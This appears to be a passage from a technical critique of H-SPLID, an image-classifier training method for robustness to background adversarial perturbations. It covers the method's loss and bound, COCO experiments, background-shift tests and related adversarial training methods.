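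- $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the usual classification loss, computed from the salient features $Z_s$ alone.
- $\mathcal{L}_s$ is the squared distance of each picture's salient features from the average of its class, so it pulls pictures of the same class together.
- $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the squared distance of the non-salient features $Z_n$ from their average over all pictures.
- $\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_s)$ measures how much the salient features depend on the input pixels $X$. Penalising it removes details that the classification loss doesn't need.
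- $\mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_n)$ measures how much the non-salient features depend on the labels $Y$. Penalising it keeps label information out of them.

No term refers to objects or backgrounds. The background should lose influence only because it is less useful for the label.

Training alternates between updating the network and updating the mask. If feature $i$ has a total spread of $T_i$ over all pictures and a spread of $W_i$ within classes, its new mask value is

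$$\beta_i = \frac{\lambda_3 T_i}{\lambda_2 W_i + \lambda_3 T_i}$$

A moving average smooths these values, and the final step rounds them at 0.5. $W_i$ can't exceed $T_i$, so with the weights used for the main experiment ($\lambda_2 = 0.1$, $\lambda_3 = 0.2$) the formula never gives less than 2/3, and every feature should be salient. Yet only 14 of the 512 features ended up salient. The other features may have stopped varying, so that the formula became zero divided by zero and the code set the mask to zero. The non-salient part would then be nearly empty instead of holding information about the background.

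### The bound and its proof

Miklautz and colleagues also state a theorem that links robustness to the salient part. For any perturbation $\delta$ with an L2 norm of at most $r$, the average change in the network's scores $h$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2 \le \frac{r R B \sqrt{ks}\,(LR + \|f(0)\|_2)}{\sigma^2 K_{\mathcal{F}} K_{\mathcal{G}}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x, z_s) + o(r)$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes, $s$ the number of salient features, $B$ a limit on the last layer's weights, and $L$ a limit on how fast the features $f$ can change with the input. The inputs must follow a normal distribution with independent values of variance $\sigma^2$, cut off at a distance $R$ from zero. $K_{\mathcal{F}}$ and $K_{\mathcal{G}}$ are bounds on the functions associated with the two similarity measures. Reducing the number of salient features from 512 to 14 divides $\sqrt{s}$ by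 about six, if nothing else changes.

Even if the theorem holds, it implies little about the distance to the decision boundary. Photographs are not independent noise, and halving all of a network's scores would halve their change without moving the boundary.

The proof also has gaps. One step replaces the average size of the gradient with the size of the average gradient, which can be much smaller. If brightening a pixel raises the score in half of the pictures and lowers it equally in the other half, the average gradient is zero although every picture is sensitive to that pixel. The proof also assumes that a single bound covers all functions in each space, but no such bound exists because each space contains every multiple of each of its functions. The theorem is better treated as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

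### Four kinds of animal

The main experiment uses COCO photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, with 4,509 for training and 1,411 for testing. Miklautz and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 100 rounds of ordinary training, then 200 more rounds with H-SPLID or an alternative. The alternatives were further ordinary training, five standard penalties on weights or features, and HBaR, an earlier method based on HSIC.

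Whole-picture attacks could change every pixel. Background attacks had to leave the animal alone, following COCO's outlines. Block attacks could change only one randomly placed background block, a quarter of the picture's width and height. The table gives accuracies, with the best of the six alternatives to ordinary training chosen separately for each column:

| Attack | PGD, ordinary | PGD, best alternative | PGD, H-SPLID | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, best alternative | AutoAttack, H-SPLID |
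|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, 25/255 | 56.3% | 60.4% | 71.9% | 42.8% | 43.3% | 62.1% |
| Block, 255/255 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 72.3% | 19.9% | 29.2% | 48.3% |
| Background, 1/255 | 75.2% | 77.9% | 78.0% | 66.8% | 74.1% | 74.2% |
| Background, 3/255 | 34.4% | 43.0% | 57.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% | 52.6% |
| Whole picture, 1/255 | 55.9% | 62.4% | 66.5% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 60.4% |
| Whole picture, 2/255 | 34.2% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 20.9% | 29.5% | 48.8% |

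Without an attack, H-SPLID scored 97.9% and the ordinary network 98.1%. At the larger budgets H-SPLID has a big advantage, which remains when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack. Top-GAP was not tested with AutoAttack. Both halves of the method contribute. In a separate comparison, accuracy under background PGD at 3/255 was 33.8% with the classification loss alone, 43.7% with $\mathcal{L}_s$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ added, 42.7% with the HSIC terms added, and 57.1% with both sets of terms added.

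The PGD results should be read with caution. Each step was about 4/255, larger than the entire budget in the background and whole-picture tests, so the attack could not make fine adjustments. In the block tests the steps were too small, because ten of them can change a pixel value by only about 40/255. The accuracy of the network trained with weight decay rose from 43.9% at a block budget of 25/255 to 76.9% at 255/255. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the attack must have been failing at the larger budget.

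AutoAttack is more reliable, but Miklautz and colleagues used its "rand" version. In Croce and Hein's released code, this version is meant for defences with random components and leaves out the gradient-free attack. Hidden gradients are therefore still possible, though there are fewer signs of them than with Top-GAP.

The error margins, mostly below one percentage point, come from repeating each attack with five random seeds and do not cover differences between training runs. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that did best under whole-picture PGD on validation pictures, but H-SPLID had many more settings to try. Its result is also sensitive to these settings. In one series of runs, halving $\lambda_3$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered accuracy under PGD at 3/255 from 57.1% to 40.5%. A separate test on photographs of skin lesions used ten seeds. Blurring everything but the lesion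 reduced accuracy to 68.4% with H-SPLID and 63.8% with ordinary training.

The experiments included no adversarially trained network for comparison. H-SPLID networks whose training had collapsed gave every picture the same label and scored 32.7% under any attack, which is a useful baseline. With an attack budget of 2/255, half the usual budget for ImageNet, the successful H-SPLID network scored 16 points higher.

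### Less sensitive to the background, or to everything

The AutoAttack results allow a rough estimate of where the gain came from. The first two columns below give the budget at which accuracy would fall to 50%, by drawing straight lines between the reported accuracies (and extending the line slightly for H-SPLID's background figure). The last column applies the linear formula for $\rho$ to infer the object margin:

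| Network | Whole picture | Background only | Object only, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.0/255 |
| H-SPLID | 1.9/255 | 3.4/255 | 4.3/255 |

All three roughly doubled. H-SPLID seems to have made the network less sensitive to small changes anywhere in the picture. If it had only taught the network to ignore the background, the object margin would have stayed near 2.0/255. The estimate treats a deep network as linear, so an attack on the animals alone would be much better evidence. The published tests don't include one, although the animal outlines it needs were already available.

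Tests with changed backgrounds gave mixed evidence on whether H-SPLID makes networks rely less on the background. On ImageNet-9, moving objects to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 22.8 points for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and by 17.2 points for one trained with H-SPLID. On CounterAnimal, which compares wildlife photographs in typical and unusual surroundings, accuracy fell by 19.9 points for the ordinary network and 19.7 for the H-SPLID one. Each figure comes from a single training run. These ImageNet networks were not tested under the adversarial attacks, and the COCO networks were not tested on new backgrounds, so the experiments can't show whether the networks that relied less on the background were also more robust.

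### Treating the background differently in adversarial training

Adversarial training already moves the boundary much farther away, so improving on it by directing attention to the object is a harder test. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reversed the idea of adversarial backgrounds by keeping the full perturbation budget during training on the pixels that most influence the network's answer and reducing it elsewhere, by 1/255 in the default setting. Accuracy without an attack rose notably on three datasets, with little or no loss of robustness. Judging by heatmaps, the network also seemed to use the object more.

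If perturbing a region in training teaches a network not to use it, this method should have had the opposite effect on the heatmaps. A possible explanation is that the method protects accuracy by perturbing less influential pixels less, and those pixels are not necessarily in the background.

HICAT, a 2026 method by Luo and colleagues, adjusts adversarial training to account for the background. Alongside the adversarial picture, it creates a second version of each picture, perturbed to make the network more confident of the right label. It computes the class scores for this second version and for its background alone, subtracts a fraction $w$ of the background's scores, and trains the network to give the resulting answer for the adversarial picture. The fraction depends on an estimate of whether the background is misleading. An earlier version, DHAT, always subtracted the background's scores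 in full.

Under the standard AutoAttack, HICAT reached 54.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.46 points higher than DHAT, and 42.85% on ImageNet at 4/255, 1.15 points higher. Accuracy on ImageNet without an attack rose by 1.22 points. Removing less of the background's influence thus gave slightly more robustness, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that a network should ignore the background.

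The estimate behind $w$ is crude, however. It subtracts the true label's probability given the background alone from its probability given the whole picture, then divides the difference by its absolute value, so the target is close to $+1$ or $-1$ for almost every picture. For a gull at sea, the target is about $+1$ whether the sea alone makes "gull" 60% likely or provides no evidence for it, provided the whole picture makes "gull" more likely. The masks also come from another network's heatmaps rather than outlines of the objects, so the background that the method subtracts may include parts of the object.
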